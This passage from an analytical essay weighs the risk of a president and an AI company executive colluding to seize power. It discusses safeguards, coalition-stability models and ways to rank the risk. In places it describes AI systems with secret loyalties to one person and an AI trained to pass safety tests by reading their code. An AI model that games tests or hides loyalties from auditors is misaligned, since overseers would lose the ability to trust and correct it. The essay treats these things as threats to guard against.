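| Outside oversight of military research | Let the president's officials do all the overseeing | A legislative committee with its own experts |
| Checks on any single national AI project | Run the project together | Legislators, courts and allied governments |

Of the safeguards, contracts fail most completely against a coalition. Forethought considers them especially promising because they are relatively easy to arrange and would address much of the risk. That is reasonable, but it depends on the company and the government distrusting each other. Once they are partners, neither wants the contract's protection any longer, and the public has no right to enforce it.

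An auditor who looks for secret loyalties compares what the AI does with what its written rules say it should do. If the rules openly tell it to obey the president, an honest auditor could approve it. Collusion also makes a secret loyalty easier to hide. On AXRP, Davidson described a smaller version of this problem inside a company, where the team that shapes an AI's personality could train it to pass the safety team's tests if the personality team could read the code for those tests. He proposed keeping the teams apart. Government testers are also separate from the company, but a president who is working with its executives could order the testers to hand over their tests.

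The armed forces would be better protected with AI from several suppliers than from one. Davidson suggested that one company's AI could control a robot while another company's AI had the power to shut it down. A president and one executive would then need a second executive to join them. But as with human soldiers, a tenth of the military's AI might be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing. An executive acting alone would have to hope the other systems did not intervene, while a president could order them not to.

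Some proposals in Forethought's appendix would work better against such a coalition. One is a ban on using autonomous weapons against people inside the country, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any domestic uprising. Another is a human-controlled off switch for military robots that does not depend on the AI's own judgment. The partners could remove either safeguard, but the change would be visible and hard to explain. Who holds the switch would also matter a great deal. A judge or a group of officers from different services would be a better choice than an official the president can dismiss.

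Besides having companies and presidents check each other, Forethought wants information to go to legislators from all the major parties, and it recommends whistleblower protection, independent auditors and oversight by courts and allied countries. Collusion between a company and a president would therefore defeat only part of the plan, and the risk of it is a reason to build the other parts first. Each safeguard should depend on at least one person or institution that neither partner can dismiss, pay or keep uninformed. Contracts and vetoes between the two partners don't meet that requirement.

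### Ordinary cooperation and junior partners

A separate entry could make the ranking worse if analysts defined the coalition too broadly. In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts, who named regulatory capture as one of their main concerns, fearing that AI labs would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. That is a serious problem, but it is much less extreme than a coup. If the "coalition" entry included every company with friends in government, it would soon look like the most likely candidate on the list because such friendships are common.

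*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* offers a way to keep the entry narrow. It separates extreme risks from the many smaller ways AI can concentrate power, and defines power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". A company that wins a tax break has not overcome a court or legislature determined to stop it. An analyst could leave out a partnership until there is some prospect of it overcoming such resistance.

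One partner also usually dominates. Rulers won most of the open fights in Russia, China and the United States, so an analyst could reasonably treat most joint attempts as the ruler's attempts. Rulers may even choose partners they can dominate. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) reviews research on how dictators try to survive threats such as palace coups and the breakup of their own coalitions, including by putting loyalists in jobs that require competence. A president who thinks this way would prefer an obedient executive with the third-best model to an ambitious one with the best, which would weaken the alliance but make the president safer within it.

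### Why two unequal partners have trouble staying together

The remaining objection is that these alliances do not last. *Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2007; final version 2008) works out which alliances can survive when nobody can enforce a political promise.

In the model, each person's power is a number. Any subgroup with more than half of a coalition's total power can expel everyone else. Those expelled lose their influence, and those who remain divide the spoils in proportion to their power. Each person therefore wants the smallest possible coalition that includes them.

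Before people in the model help to expel a colleague, they also consider whether they will be next. A coalition is therefore defined as self-enforcing if it has no subgroup that is both strong enough to expel the rest and itself self-enforcing. This definition refers to itself, so it starts from the case of one person, who is always self-enforcing because nobody else is left to expel them.

Suppose a president has 60 units of power and an executive has 40. Expelling someone requires more than 50, so the president could expel the executive and be safe alone, which means the pair is not self-enforcing. The same is true at 51 and 49. Under majority rule, two partners are safe from each other only if they have exactly equal power, and even then a small change would put one of them at risk.

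A coalition of three can be more stable than a coalition of two. Suppose a president has 45 units of power, an executive 30 and a general 25. None has a majority alone. The executive and the general have 55 together, so they could expel the president. But the executive would then have 30 of the remaining 55 units, more than half, and could expel the general. The general would therefore refuse. The weaker member of each of the other two pairs faces the same risk, so all three stay. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), an earlier version of the paper, concludes that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones.

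Too much power can even leave someone without allies. If a second executive with 80 units joins the same three people, the total rises to 180. The newcomer is the strongest of the four but falls short of the 90 needed to win alone. The original three have 100 between them and know that none of them can safely betray the others, so they shut the newcomer out. For the same reason, officials and rival companies might join forces against an executive whose company was far ahead.

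AI could turn the stable coalition of three into an unstable coalition of two by making the general unnecessary. The general's 25 units would go to whoever the military AI obeyed. If it obeyed the president, the president would have 70 units against the executive's 30 and could expel the executive. If it secretly obeyed the executive, the executive would have 55 against the president's 45 and could expel the president.

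### Law, repeated dealing and AI

The model describes countries, unlike the United States, where political promises are worthless. A law or a court can make it harder for one partner to expel the other. In the model, this would be like requiring two-thirds of the total power to expel a partner. The president with 60 units could no longer expel the executive with 40, although a president with 70 still could.

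An executive who helps a president escape the courts therefore gives up their protection as well. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon because judges were willing to rule against the government. A company that helped to end judicial independence would have no court to protect it if the government later acted against it. This is a good reason for an executive to refuse, but it assumes the executive expects the alliance to put the president beyond the courts' reach.

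Repeated dealing may also discourage partners from cheating each other, since a customer who cheats a supplier today may not get a delivery tomorrow. The model leaves this out because it treats the spoils as fixed and an expelled member as powerless. Suppose instead that the alliance produces 100 units of benefit a year and the president gets 60. If expelling the executive slowed AI development so much that the total fell to 50, the president would lose even by keeping all of it. Once AI can do most of the research itself, the total might fall only to 90, and a president who kept all of it would gain. The partnership lasts as long as the executive is hard to replace, however many deals the two have made.

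Other supporters can also help hold a leader to a promise. The economist Roger Myerson's *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) examines why people hesitate to back a new leader who may not reward them after winning. A leader can recruit more support by giving followers a forum where they could act together against a leader who cheats one of them. Two partners have no such forum, but a president who worked with five AI executives might have one, because the other four would notice what happened to the fifth. But they might be pleased to lose a competitor, as some of Russia's oligarchs were.

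The result could be different if the partners controlled AI jointly, because neither could then expel the other, even if one had 90 units of power and the other 10. This would remove the objection that coalitions are unstable. The case for a separate entry would then be strongest, because the pair would behave like a single candidate.

The model also adds the powers of an executive and a president together, so partners with 60 and 40 always make 100. But a pair that passes the joint-success test can do more together than the sum of what its members can do apart. The model therefore understates how dangerous such a pair is. It also slightly understates the pair's stability, because a partner who expels the other loses the extra power.

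Instability is a weaker objection than it seems, because an alliance only has to last long enough to take power. If the president expels the executive a month later, the country still has a president whom nobody can remove. A ranking meant to predict who will end up in charge can count that outcome under the president, but one meant to help prevent it has to consider the earlier stage, when the president still needed the executive. Instability reduces the risk mainly by discouraging partners from joining, and that works only on executives who realise they are likely to be expelled. Some executives may be overconfident, or content to take a large payment in advance.

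### Three ways to show the coalition

A separate entry makes the total easy to read and draws attention to safeguards that work against collusion. But the number of possible coalitions grows quickly. A list of six executives, one president and three generals contains 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three, most of them implausible. Naming the coalition also encourages people to look for examples, which can lead them to list ordinary contracts as coup risks.

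A more modest option is to keep the separate entries for executives and heads of government and add a link recording how much they share. With the invented numbers from before, executives would have 7%, heads of government 9%, and the two would share 4%, so the total is 7 + 9 − 4, or 12%. This is easy to update, because the analyst only has to change the link when a president quarrels with one executive and befriends another. The disadvantage is that readers remember rankings and ignore notes about them, so many would add the 7 and the 9 and get 16%.

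The ranking could instead list routes to power, such as military AI that openly obeys one person, AI with a secret loyalty, or exclusive access to a much stronger model. An analyst would then ask who could take each route and whose help they would need. This suits engineers and legislators, who can require an off switch on military robots without knowing whether a president or an executive is more likely to misuse them. But some plots would still be counted twice, because one plot can use exclusive access to create a secret loyalty. Published lists of "pathways", such as the one by 80,000 Hours, may also in effect be lists of people. And a list of routes gives little help to journalists or voters who want to know whom to watch.

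For now, the link is the best choice for a ranking of people. It keeps the counting correct without treating every friendly executive as a conspirator. It also fits the United States in late 2026, where a president could choose among several suppliers and no executive has offered a president a personally obedient AI. People who design safeguards would do better with a list of routes that notes whether collusion between a company and the government makes each one easier.

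An analyst should replace the link with a separate entry when a pair passes the joint-success test and its members have begun to weaken a check on them. The easiest thing to watch is the number of companies able to supply the armed forces. If it fell to one, whether because the president ordered a merger or because the others could not keep up, the president would need that company's chief executive in a way that Trump has not needed Altman, Musk or Amodei.
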